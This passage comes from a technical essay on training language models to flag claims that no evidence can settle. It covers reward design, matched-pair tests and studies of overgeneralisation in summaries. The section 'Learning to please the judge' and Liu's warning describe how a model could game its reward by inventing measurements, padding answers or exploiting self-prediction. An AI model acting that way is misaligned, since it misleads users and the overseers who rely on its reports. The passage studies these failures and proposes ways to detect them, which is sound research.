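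The choice of questions also contributed. With randomly chosen questions, metacognitive feedback brought Qwen3 8B to 0.76 rather than 0.83. The choice of dataset made less difference, as both 8B models still had average scores of 0.80 to 0.81 when trained on mathematics problems or on SelfAware, which includes many unanswerable questions.

Llama 3.1 8B did much worse when the researchers changed the details of the multiplier:

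| Version | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.84 | 41% |
| Multiply by Z instead of 1 + Z | 0.69 | 17% |
| Multiply by 2 + Z | 0.76 | 22% |
| Multiply the whole advantage, including the other rewards | 0.71 | 17% |
| Multiply for below-average answers too | 0.69 | 19% |
| Count a sentence as faithful only within 0.05 | 0.74 | 28% |

Several of these seemingly minor changes cut accuracy by half or more, so anyone who adapts the method to grounding flags will probably need to tune it again.

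Liu and colleagues also tried giving the model a separate reward for predicting its own faithfulness. They warn that a model could exploit this reward by stating poor confidence figures and correctly predicting that they are poor. When this reward replaced the one for faithfulness, the score was 0.71 and accuracy was 21 per cent.

### Claims without an outcome

The Brier score needs an outcome of 1 or 0. No observation can supply one for "cruelty is wrong", so the developers must decide what to use instead. The table shows the confidence that would earn the highest reward under each choice.

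| Treatment of the claim | Confidence that earns most | What the model would learn to write |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as false | 0 | It is almost impossible that cruelty is wrong. |
| Score it as true | 1 | Cruelty is wrong. |
| Set the outcome at one half | 0.5 | There is an even chance that cruelty is wrong. |
| Skip it | Any | Whatever it wrote before |
| Score it against the model's consistency | The measured consistency | A firm statement, if it always condemns cruelty |

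Scoring uncheckable claims as false is the most harmful choice, because the denial of an uncheckable claim is usually uncheckable too. The model would learn to call both "time is an illusion" and "time is not an illusion" unlikely, although one must be true if both use the words in the same sense. Scoring such claims as 0.5 avoids that contradiction, but it makes every metaphysical claim sound like a guess about a hidden coin toss. Liu and Wang treat inconclusive evidence in much the same way in their training examples.

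If training skips claims with no known answer, the model learns nothing false from them, but it also gets no guidance on how to word them. Its wording will depend on what it learned from other claims, and a model trained mostly on well-documented facts may discuss metaphysics in the same firm tone.

Some rewards treat a claim as true until evidence contradicts it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer one point if it contradicts none of the documents that a search returns, and no points otherwise. "I don't know" also earns the point. This works well for facts. The share of short factual questions that Qwen3 8B answered wrongly fell from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30 claims to about 14, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

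An uncheckable claim would often earn the point as well, since a search may return nothing that contradicts "everything exists because nothingness is unstable". If the search returned an essay by a philosopher who disagrees, the same claim might earn nothing. Chen and colleagues trained on requests that call for verifiable facts, so their experiments don't show how often this would happen. The risk is that a model learns to replace facts it might get wrong with grand statements that no document contradicts.

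The faithfulness reward compares the model only with itself, so it doesn't require a known outcome. But for the same reason, it gives the model no incentive to add a grounding flag.

### Rewarding the right label

Developers could instead reward the model when its flag matches the grounding level that annotators chose. Annotators can label "time is an illusion" as uncheckable without deciding whether it is true, so every claim can have a label to compare the flag with.

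Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs*, propose a related reward for search assistants. A separate *reward model*, which learns to score answers, penalises invented answers to unanswerable questions and rewards a fixed refusal. In their labels, "unanswerable" means the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. If the passages covered neither topic, a question about when the railway reached a village would get the same label as one about why anything exists. The design shows that a reward can use labels in place of outcomes, but the model learns only the distinction the labels make.

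A proper scoring rule can work with labels too. The model would state a probability for each grounding level, and the penalty would be the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the annotator's choice. If 70 per cent of informed annotators call the theory of inflation extrapolation and 30 per cent call it speculation, the model would minimise its average penalty by stating 0.7 and 0.3, so training would preserve the annotators' disagreement.

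But this reward trains the model to predict what annotators will say. If annotators routinely label moral claims as uncheckable but overlook equally uncheckable claims in physics, the most accurate prediction repeats their bias, and more training makes the model better at reproducing it. The annotators' written reasons for their labels offer some protection, because a reviewer can reject a label if the reason for it is poor.

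Confidence and grounding could have separate rewards in the same training run. The faithfulness reward would score a confidence figure given after each sentence, and the label reward would score the flag. "Cruelty is wrong" could then earn both rewards in full with a confidence of 1 and a flag marking it as uncheckable. Keeping the figure outside the prose would also prevent a judge from mistaking the flag for doubt. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

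### Why a model may flag too little or too much

Even with perfect labels, a simple reward for accuracy gives a model little reason to flag anything. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, 200 of which can't be checked. If it flags none, it is right about the 800 checkable claims and is 80 per cent accurate. If it flags 60 per cent of the uncheckable claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the checkable ones, it is right about 120 uncheckable claims and 720 checkable ones, which raises its accuracy to only 84 per cent.

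All that work gains four points. If the rate of false flags rose to 15 per cent, the gain would disappear. When uncheckable claims are rarer, as they are in most conversations, the same skill at flagging lowers the score:

| | No flags | Catches 60%, with 10% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if 20% of claims are beyond checking | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy if 5% are beyond checking | 95% | 88.5% |
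| Balanced accuracy in either case | 50% | 75% |

*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of uncheckable claims that the model flags and the share of checkable claims that it leaves unflagged. A model that flags nothing gets 0 and 100 per cent, which average 50. The model that flags gets 60 and 90 per cent, which average 75, so flagging nothing no longer looks like a good policy.

Balanced accuracy has the opposite drawback of encouraging too many flags. Under ordinary accuracy, flagging a claim raises the expected score only when the claim is more than 50 per cent likely to be uncheckable. Under balanced accuracy, it does so whenever that probability exceeds the overall share of uncheckable claims. If the share is 20 per cent, a model scores best by flagging even a claim that has a 25 per cent chance of being uncheckable, although three out of four such flags would be wrong. If the share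 is 5 per cent, the model in the table still scores 75 per cent while producing 30 correct flags and 95 false ones per 1,000 claims, and readers would soon ignore flags that were wrong so often.

Developers can set this trade-off directly by choosing a cost for each mistake. If a false flag costs a and a missing flag costs b, a flag pays off when the probability that the claim is beyond checking is greater than

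a / (a + b).

If a missing flag is as bad as a false one, the model should flag a claim when the probability that it needs a flag is above 50 per cent. If a missing flag is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. How bad each error is depends on the use. A teacher preparing a lesson on cosmology may prefer a few unnecessary flags to a missing one, while someone who asks for a recipe will want hardly any.

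A model may also not learn to flag claims because it never produces a flag during training. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question, so it can't reinforce flags if none of the 32 answers contains one. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their training could increase the use of "I don't know" because the original model could already say it. Developers therefore need to fine-tune a model on flagged text before rewarding flags.

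### Learning to please the judge

Reinforcement learning produces far more text than people can label, so a judge model has to assign most of the grounding levels. Training then rewards the model for whatever the judge accepts, even when the judge is wrong.

Experiments with factual rewards show that a poorly chosen reward can make answers less accurate. When Chen and colleagues used a judge's rating of overall quality as the reward, the share of false claims in Qwen3 8B's long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. The judge's ratings depended more on detail than on accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

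Rewarding the model for the share of its claims that were supported reduced errors, but the model also learned to write irrelevant facts and trivially true generalities. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. In a separate experiment, even the all-or-nothing reward could lead to very short answers if the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak.

A model can game grounding flags in similar ways. If the judge associates philosophical words with uncheckable claims, the model can earn points by flagging any claim that contains them. If each correct label earns a point, the model can add claims that are easy to classify, such as "water contains hydrogen". It can also drop the disputed claim about inflation, which would make its labels more accurate but its answer less informative. If the judge gives higher scores to detailed reasons, the model may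 invent a measurement to put in the flag.

Preference pairs with identical claims remove the incentive to add or drop claims, and fact-checking each flag separately reduces the reward for inventing evidence. Neither helps if the judge is wrong about which claims can be checked. To detect such errors, annotators should label a random sample of new answers throughout training without seeing the judge's labels. If the model's reward keeps rising while its agreement with the annotators stays flat, it is learning to match the judge's errors, and developers should pause training and correct the judge before continuing.

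## Testing whether flags follow changes in the evidence

A trained model may produce sensible flags for the wrong reason. If it has learned to flag anything that sounds reflective, it will still do well on test passages written in that style. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that research on hedging has not separated performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of uncertainty. Testers can separate the two for grounding flags by changing one feature of a claim at a time and checking whether the flag changes when it should.

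Linguists already test models with minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced the method for language models in 2018 to test whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Matched pairs for grounding are harder to write because a claim's level of grounding depends on its meaning and on the existing evidence.

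### Four kinds of matched pair

| Pair | What stays the same | Example | Should the flag change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Topic and tone | "The village choir sings louder than its rival" and "The village choir sings more beautifully than its rival" | Yes |
| Tone | The claim and its level | "The choir's mean sound level exceeds its rival's" and "The choir's way louder than that other lot" | No |
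| Equal confidence | The model's confidence | "Salt dissolves in water" and "People ought to keep their promises" | Yes |
| Evidence | The question | "Did fire sink the ship?", with and without a divers' report of charred timbers | Yes |

The model has to write the claims itself, since flags apply to its own text. Testers can give it a few notes, including one version of the claim, and ask for a paragraph that includes all of them. They then make the same request with the other version in a new conversation, and repeat both requests several times because the wording varies between answers.

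Tone pairs should include uncheckable claims as well as checkable ones. Otherwise a model that never flags anything would pass.

To build equal-confidence pairs, testers estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how consistently it answers when sampled repeatedly. Hedges would be a poor substitute because, as Terranova and colleagues note, they don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence. The estimates are noisy, so the model may seem equally confident in two claims by chance. After pairing the claims, testers should estimate confidence again for both groups, using fresh answers. If the groups' averages now differ, the matching has failed.

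Evidence pairs work best with invented subjects, such as a ship that never existed, so that the model can't rely on memory. They also need two controls, neither of which should change the flag. One is an irrelevant passage of the same length. The other is a survey in which 90 per cent of people agree that promises ought to be kept, which shows what people think but doesn't make the moral claim checkable.

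The next table shows why testers need all four kinds. It compares a model that tracks grounding with one that imitates style and one that flags low-confidence claims.

| Pair | Flag if the model tracks grounding | Flag if it imitates style | Flag if it marks low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Changes | Stays | Changes only if confidence differs |
| Tone | Stays | Changes | Stays |
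| Equal confidence | Changes | Depends on the wording | Stays |
| Evidence | Changes | Stays | Changes if the evidence alters confidence |

A model that only marks low confidence could pass on tone and evidence, and perhaps on checkability too. Equal-confidence pairs would expose it.

### Measuring flags and boundaries

A flag is correct if the claim needs one and the flag gives the right level. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of claims needing a flag that get a correct one. Neither measure covers hedges, so developers still need cMFG to check whether training has disturbed them.

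Precision and recall count a flag one sentence late as a complete failure, although a reader would find it much more useful than no flag. *Boundary distance* captures this difference by counting the sentences between a change in grounding level and the nearest flag, with each flag matched to only one change. Suppose the level changes at sentences 4 and 8 of a ten-sentence answer, and the model flags sentences 4 and 10. The distances are 0 and 2, for an average of 1. Testers should also record whether each flag is early or late. A reader who reaches a late flag has already taken some speculation for fact, and a disclaimer at the end of a long answer can come twenty sentences late.

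In this example, a model that flagged every sentence would have a perfect boundary distance of 0, but only two of its ten flags would be in the right place, so its precision would be 20 per cent. Testers should therefore report both figures and the number of boundaries that had no flag. When a sentence changes level at a comma, they also need to check which half the flag covers.

The last measure is the effect of grounding once confidence is held fixed. Testers sort claims into bands by confidence and compare flag rates within each band:

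grounding effect = Σ (band's share of claims) × (flag rate for uncheckable claims − flag rate for checkable claims).

A hypothetical model flags 70 per cent of the claims it is unsure of and 10 per cent of those it is sure of, regardless of their grounding.

| | Low confidence | High confidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 uncheckable claims | 56 of 80 flagged | 2 of 20 flagged | 58% |
| 100 checkable claims | 14 of 20 flagged | 8 of 80 flagged | 22% |
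| Gap | 0 points | 0 points | 36 points |

The overall gap of 36 points arises only because the model happens to have low confidence in most of the uncheckable claims. The grounding effect is zero, so the gap is not good evidence that the model can identify uncheckable claims.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose testers write 200 checkability pairs but don't control for tone, so most of the uncheckable versions sound like essays and most of the checkable ones sound like reports. The model flags 75 per cent of the uncheckable versions and 45 per cent of the checkable ones. The testers then rewrite every claim in the same plain style and run the test again.

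| | Original styles | One shared style |
|---|---|---|
| Uncheckable versions flagged (recall) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 128 of 200 (64%) |
| Checkable versions flagged | 90 of 200 (45%) | 112 of 200 (56%) |
| Gap | 30 points | 8 points |
| Precision | 62.5% | 53.3% |

Removing the difference in style eliminated 22 of the original 30 points. Flags placed at random in this set would have a precision of 50 per cent, so 53.3 per cent is hardly better than chance.

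Whether the remaining 8 points are real depends on how often the model treated the two versions of a pair differently. Let b be the number of pairs in which it flagged only the uncheckable version, c the number in which it flagged only the checkable one, and n the number of pairs. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b is 38 and c is 22, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 15.5 points. If b were 58 and c 42, the gap would still be 8 points, but the interval would run from about −2 to 18 and include zero.

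With the smaller numbers, the model flagged only the right version in 38 pairs, or 19 per cent. It treated both versions alike in 140 and flagged only the wrong version in the other 22, which leaves a net difference of 8 percentage points. The developers should not report the original gap as a sign that the model tracks grounding. The obvious remedy is to add more counterexamples to the training text, such as dry sentences about value and lyrical ones about measurements. Single words like "beautifully" could also account for the 8 points, so the testers should test a simple word-counting program on the same pairs.

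Even at its original flag rates, the model would serve users badly, because uncheckable claims are much rarer in ordinary conversation than in matched pairs. If 50 in every 1,000 claims were uncheckable, the model would produce about 38 correct flags and 428 false ones, a precision of 8 per cent.

### Experiments that change the evidence

No published experiment appears to run all these tests on grounding flags, but several change the evidence and measure how models respond. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) generated 150 short stories from five templates. In one, somebody hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. The toy "has to" be in the blue box if the story rules out red and green, but "may" be there if it rules out only red. Eight open models chose between the two expressions, and the researchers also counted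 how often a model got both versions of a story right.

| Model | Accuracy | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

A model that always answered "has to" would be right half the time and never get a pair right. Qwen2 7B came close to this. Its two figures imply that it chose the same expression for both versions about 98 per cent of the time. Scoring by pairs exposes this habit, which ordinary accuracy can hide, so it would also suit a test of flags.

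In a second experiment, the models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt". In one story, Hunter moves a pear from a bottle to an envelope while Ella is away. The right choices include "I know the pear is in the envelope" and "I doubt Ella will look for the pear in the envelope". Accuracy ranged from 36 to 73 per cent, and no model got all eight statements about a story right more than 5.6 per cent of the time. The models handled statements about facts better than statements about what the characters believed.

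These experiments resemble evidence pairs because the right expression depends on what the story reveals. But the claims about where the toy is and where Ella will look can both be checked, by opening the box or watching her. A model could choose the right expression every time and still be unable to tell these claims from one that can't be checked, such as a claim about the purpose of the universe. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

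In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) changed the evidence more thoroughly. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with known answers, and added passages that supported the answer, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 73.0% |
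| Supports the answer | 0.99 | 91.5% |
| Half of the supporting passage | 0.95 | 82.0% |
| Supporting passage plus sentences that contradict it | 0.98 | 90.5% |
| Contradicting sentences only | 0.88 | 67.5% |
| Passage from a different question | 0.86 | 70.0% |
| Right answer reached by guesswork or vague memory | 0.90 | 88.0% |

GPT-4o often adopted an answer that the passage presented as a guess. This raised its accuracy by 15 points, while its stated confidence fell slightly. A reader would want to know that the answer came from someone's guess, but can't learn that from a confidence figure. Kim and colleagues measured confidence and accuracy but not the wording of the answers, so their results don't show whether the model would have mentioned the guess.

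When the prompt contained both the supporting passage and sentences that contradicted it, confidence was nearly as high as with the supporting passage alone. A careful writer would at least mention the conflict. An irrelevant passage lowered confidence, though it should have made no difference. It did so less when it came from an unrelated field, so the irrelevant control in an evidence pair should be about the same subject as the question.

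Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker evidence for the same answer. The models stated more confidence when a passage cited an authoritative source instead of an anonymous post, and when it gave more detail, but their answers were less accurate in both cases. Confidence therefore responds to signs of good evidence, but since every question had a known answer, the experiment can't show whether a model distinguishes claims with weak evidence from claims that no evidence could settle.

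### Experiments that change the source

People often treat hearsay as weaker evidence than something they have learned for themselves. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether models do the same. If the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, for example, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The study used 240 situations like this, each with one sentence that made a conclusion more likely and one that made it less likely. The prompt introduced the sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The model gave a probability for the conclusion with and without the new sentence, in separate conversations.

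Jhang ran the test on 15 combinations of model and settings, using half of the situations for most of them. When the prompt presented the sentence as something learned, the probability moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Presenting it as hearsay reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the combinations, and the other two showed no reliable reduction.

GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell from 25.3 to 19.9 points. The share of its probabilities that moved the wrong way rose from 9.2 to 11.7 per cent, and OLMo 2 7B's rose from 16.3 to 22.1 per cent. If the models had simply given hearsay less weight, their probabilities would have moved less, but no more of them would have moved the wrong way.

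This example changes only the source and keeps the content fixed, and it shows that a few words about the source can affect a model's confidence. A grounding test would instead need to measure whether the model's own answer identifies the information as hearsay. Changing the source also doesn't affect whether the claim can be checked, since anyone could go and see whether there was a festival.

The Turkish study by Karakaş and Şimşek did look at wording. Native speakers used the ending of *geldi* more often when the source was trustworthy. The researchers gave ten models 200 such sentences in three formats: filling the blank freely, filling it with a past-tense verb, and choosing between two given words. Gemma 3 27B followed the human pattern in all three. When told to use a past-tense verb, it used the ending in 98 per cent of its usable answers for trustworthy sources and 84 per cent for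 the others.

Another model, Orbita, used the ending less often for trustworthy sources when it filled the blank freely (67.5 per cent against 81.5), but slightly more often when it chose between two words (91 per cent against 84). In the two-word format, no model's difference remained statistically reliable after correction for the number of models tested. Many models mostly chose the same ending whatever the source.

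Grounding flags need testing in more than one format because a model that picks the right flag from a list may not produce one in an ordinary answer. The study doesn't address checkability directly, since a neighbour's report that the water is off is as easy to check as the council's.

### Experiments that change the wording

Changing a single verb can alter a model's response considerably. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. They used 500 true and 500 false claims and 18 expressions of belief. The table shows how much more accurate the models were when the claim was true.

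| Expression | Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | +50 points |
| I am certain | +49 points |
| I believe | +28 points |
| I seriously doubt | −14 points |

Nguyen and Salim explain this as task confusion. The models often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question about the user. When reasoning traces included such a check, they led to the right answer for 25 per cent of false claims, compared with 76 per cent for the other traces. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent for the four verbs of positive belief, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37 per cent.

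A similar confusion could affect flags on attributed claims. A model might flag "My uncle believes that time is an illusion" as uncheckable, even though someone could check it by asking the uncle. The experiment used only claims with clear answers, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. Testers can include such sentences among their checkability pairs to find out.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, offer a useful way to build tone pairs. They used templates to express each of 3,462 false claims, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 ways that varied the form, source, certainty and tone, then tested whether 18 models accepted the claim. Orders ("Remember that ..."), formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with children were more persuasive than average. Weak certainty and reports of somebody's belief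 were less persuasive than average.

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of versions, but some versions change more than the tone. One child-directed example asks where the French king lives and answers "in London", which adds a king and never mentions a capital. If a flag changed between that example and the plain version, the extra claim could be the cause. The experiment also measured whether models believed the user, not how they described their own evidence.

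Testers also need a way to recognise flags, and counting stock phrases is not enough. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) assembled 104 questions on subjects from chemistry to aesthetics, most of them from existing collections, and asked eight models each question in five phrasings. One phrasing asked what experts generally think, and another asked for the model's personal position. A program counted phrases such as "I think", and two judge models classified sentences by whether they expressed the tested model's own view.

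All eight models expressed their own views in a larger share of sentences when asked for a personal position. The increase ranged from 9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55 for Gemma 3 27B. When the question was neutral, most models rarely used phrases like "I think", although 27 to 48 per cent of their sentences expressed a view. A program that searched for such phrases would have missed nearly all of those sentences.

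The 104 questions include 24 about textbook facts and 15 about aesthetic or cultural judgement, so comparing these categories could have shown whether models distinguish what can be checked from what can't. A sensible model would take a personal position on a painting when invited, but not on the rate of a chemical reaction. Liu and Ren didn't save the data needed for this comparison, which they call the most obvious missing analysis. Their overall scores therefore provide little evidence about grounding.

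### Checking the pairs and the judges

People should confirm that each pair changes only what it is supposed to change. For the English grammar benchmark BLiMP, 20 people judged each pair in a sample, and the majority agreed with the intended answer for 96.4 per cent of pairs, according to *BLiMP-RO* (2026). For the Russian version, linguistics students answered a more useful question, whether a pair isolated the intended contrast. Raters of grounding pairs need to know the subject, for the same reasons annotators do.

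For tone pairs, testers can follow *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of bias in hiring software. Its researchers read the hedged and confident versions of each interview answer side by side to make sure both contained the same facts and examples. Karakaş and Şimşek had a separate group rate how credible their sources seemed, then revised or removed items that didn't show the intended difference. Testers should also balance sentence length and rare words between versions, since both can affect results.

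Testing a model on thousands of answers requires a judge model to find the flags. If people label the claims before the test, the judge only has to decide whether a flag is present and what level it indicates. Testers should then compare a sample of the judge's decisions with those of people who haven't seen the judge's answers. Nguyen and Salim did this with 200 reasoning traces. Cohen's kappa between the judge's labels and their own was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Liu and Ren had no human labels and didn't record how often their two judges disagreed, so the accuracy of their counts is unknown.

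Model judges can also be tuned to rate checkability. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 1, for pure opinion or rhetoric, to 5, for an article full of claims that evidence could refute. Two people and several models rated 100 articles. The main judge's agreement with each person had an alpha of at least 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The researchers had tuned its instructions to match human ratings, and other models given the same instructions without further tuning agreed somewhat less. Testers who tune a judge this way should measure its agreement on items they didn't use for tuning.

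The scale rates the density of checkable claims in an article, so it can't show where an answer changes level. Its ratings also correlated only weakly with an earlier benchmark's "verifiability" score, which measures what resources a fact-checker would need. Two judges can therefore each be reliable while measuring different things under similar names.

A judge may be sensitive to style too. If it detects "nobody has tested this" more often in formal prose, it will report a difference between the two versions in a tone pair that isn't in the model's flags. Testers can check for this by inserting identical flags into both versions of a sample of pairs and comparing how often the judge finds them.

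### Held-out subjects and a pass mark

The test should cover subjects that the training text left out. If developers train a model on flagged passages about cosmology, ethics and dinosaurs, they can test it on music, law and cookery. Probes that worked well on one subject did much worse on others, and the same may be true of flags. Dividing the pairs at random isn't enough, because the model could then learn which words go with a flag in each subject. Developers also have to keep near-copies of test items out of the training text. Jhang's situations came from photograph captions, and no photograph appeared in both the practice set and the main test.

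Developers should set the pass marks before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to emphasise whichever measure turned out best. The marks below are a proposal, and a medical service might want stricter ones than a travel guide. "Reliably" means that the whole 95 per cent interval meets the mark.

| Test on held-out subjects | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Checkability pairs | Flag rates reliably differ by more than 30 points |
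| Tone pairs | Flag rates reliably differ by less than 5 points |
| Equal-confidence pairs | Flag rates reliably differ by more than 20 points |
| Evidence pairs | Relevant evidence reliably lowers the flag rate by more than 20 points, and irrelevant passages reliably change it by less than 5 |
| Boundaries | At least 80 per cent have a flag in the right sentence |
| Precision in ordinary answers | At least 70 per cent |

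A model should have to reach the passing score on every measure. If the scores were averaged, a model could pass because of strong results on checkability pairs even though its flags change with the tone.

It takes more pairs to show that tone has little effect on flagging than to show that checkability has a large effect. Suppose a change of tone adds or removes a flag in 10 per cent of pairs. With 200 pairs, the confidence interval extends about 4.4 points on either side of the estimate, so the model would pass only if the two flag rates were within 0.6 points of each other. With 600 pairs, the interval extends only 2.5 points each way, and a model with a difference of 2 points would pass.

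Jhang's study is a good model for the rest of the plan. Before the main test, Jhang fixed the hypotheses, the smallest difference that would matter (5 points for changes in probability), the treatment of missing answers and the wording of each possible verdict. Hearsay reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's movement by 5.4 points, with a lower limit of 3.8, so the verdict was that the estimate reached the required size but its lower limit did not. Jhang kept a digital fingerprint of the plan, which would reveal later changes, but didn't deposit the plan in a public registry. Developers who want outsiders to trust their results should keep a fingerprint and register the plan publicly.

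The model in the worked example would fail, since even the top of its interval, 15.5 points, is far below 30. Its developers could retrain it and test it again, but they would need new pairs in new subjects, because the old pairs become part of the training process once the developers use those results to decide what to change.

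## How flags are lost in summaries and long conversations

Matched pairs test whether a model flags claims in short answers to fresh requests, but people also ask models to summarize other people's texts, and some talk to one chatbot for weeks. A summary can drop the limits its source stated. In a long conversation, a discussion of physics can turn into a private cosmology without the user or the model noting where the evidence ran out.

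### Limits that disappear from summaries

In one clinical trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary replaced a checked result with a general claim extrapolated from it, and did not flag the change.

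The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders marked a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- It described a whole category, such as "children", with no number or quantifier.
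- It reported a result in the present tense. For example, coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats in a study, but in a summary it "does not significantly increase" them.
- It recommended an action.

Such conclusions can be reasonable, and 54 per cent of the original abstracts already contained one. Peters and Chin-Yee counted how often a summary went further than its source, without judging whether the evidence justified the conclusions. Their standard is fair when a user has asked only for a summary.

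The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves had one. The accuracy prompt was an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
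| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across both kinds of abstract, six of the ten models generalised reliably more than the originals did. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not, but the difference between the groups could be small. ChatGPT-4.5 was in the first group with 41 generalised summaries, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the second with 40.

Asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95 per cent interval 1.11 to 3.26), which would raise a 50 per cent chance of overgeneralising to about 66 per cent. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they didn't test this. A model may also interpret "accurate" as free of false statements, and a broad statement about a drug may well be true.

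In *NEJM Journal Watch*, specialists summarise new research for other doctors. Their summaries of the full articles generalised about as often as the articles did. The odds of generalising were nearly five times higher for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than for the specialists' summaries. The gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

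Many of the broadened claims still contained "may" or "suggests" but had lost the original limits on which patients, which dose and how many weeks. A hedge doesn't supply those details. A score for faithful calibration could therefore stay the same even if a summary dropped everything that told readers what the evidence covered.

### Later evidence on summaries

There seems to be no direct replication of the study, but related experiments have found similar results. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested whether models preserve a text's certainty when they rewrite it, and found that most tended to increase it. In one real case, Qwen3 8B turned a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan into a definite conclusion. Most of the change in scientific texts came with the first rewrite, whereas in medical texts it built up over repeated paraphrases. A test with a single summary would therefore underestimate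 the problem wherever notes pass through several models.

Much newer models also overstate what papers have established. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied various research questions. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the systems had not seen in training and could not find by searching. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it answered that 98 per cent of these questions were unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8 per cent, and for most of the others it described related work as having already covered most of the question.

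The six systems claimed 43 times that a paper had answered all or nearly all of one of these questions, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the systems check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. So they could usually find a paper's limits but left them out when they wrote about it. Among 22 models given the same papers, those with higher general scores judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their answers.

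### Detecting and preventing the loss

Peters and Chin-Yee propose their procedure as a standard test for new models. To check for lost flags, a tester can list every limit and flag in the source before giving it to the model, then look for each one in the summary. The sign of a loss is that the flag is missing and its claim has moved to a different grounding level.

A judge model can do some of this checking if it is given the right questions. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has one question about whether a summary leaves out hedges such as "may" and another about whether it turns a speculative idea into an established fact. Only the second concerns grounding. Counting familiar hedges is a poor substitute even for the first. When a model compressed transcripts of Japanese videos in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical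 Misinformation Detection* (2026), it tended to remove conversational hedges, but formal ones did not decline, so a count of formal hedges would have missed the change.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, had the clearest effect on generalisation of any remedy. At 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7, which would take a 50 per cent chance down to about 19 per cent. But most people use models through a chat window without this setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. They didn't test this, and it would leave part of the problem, since "dulaglutide was effective in young people" still omits the 26 weeks.

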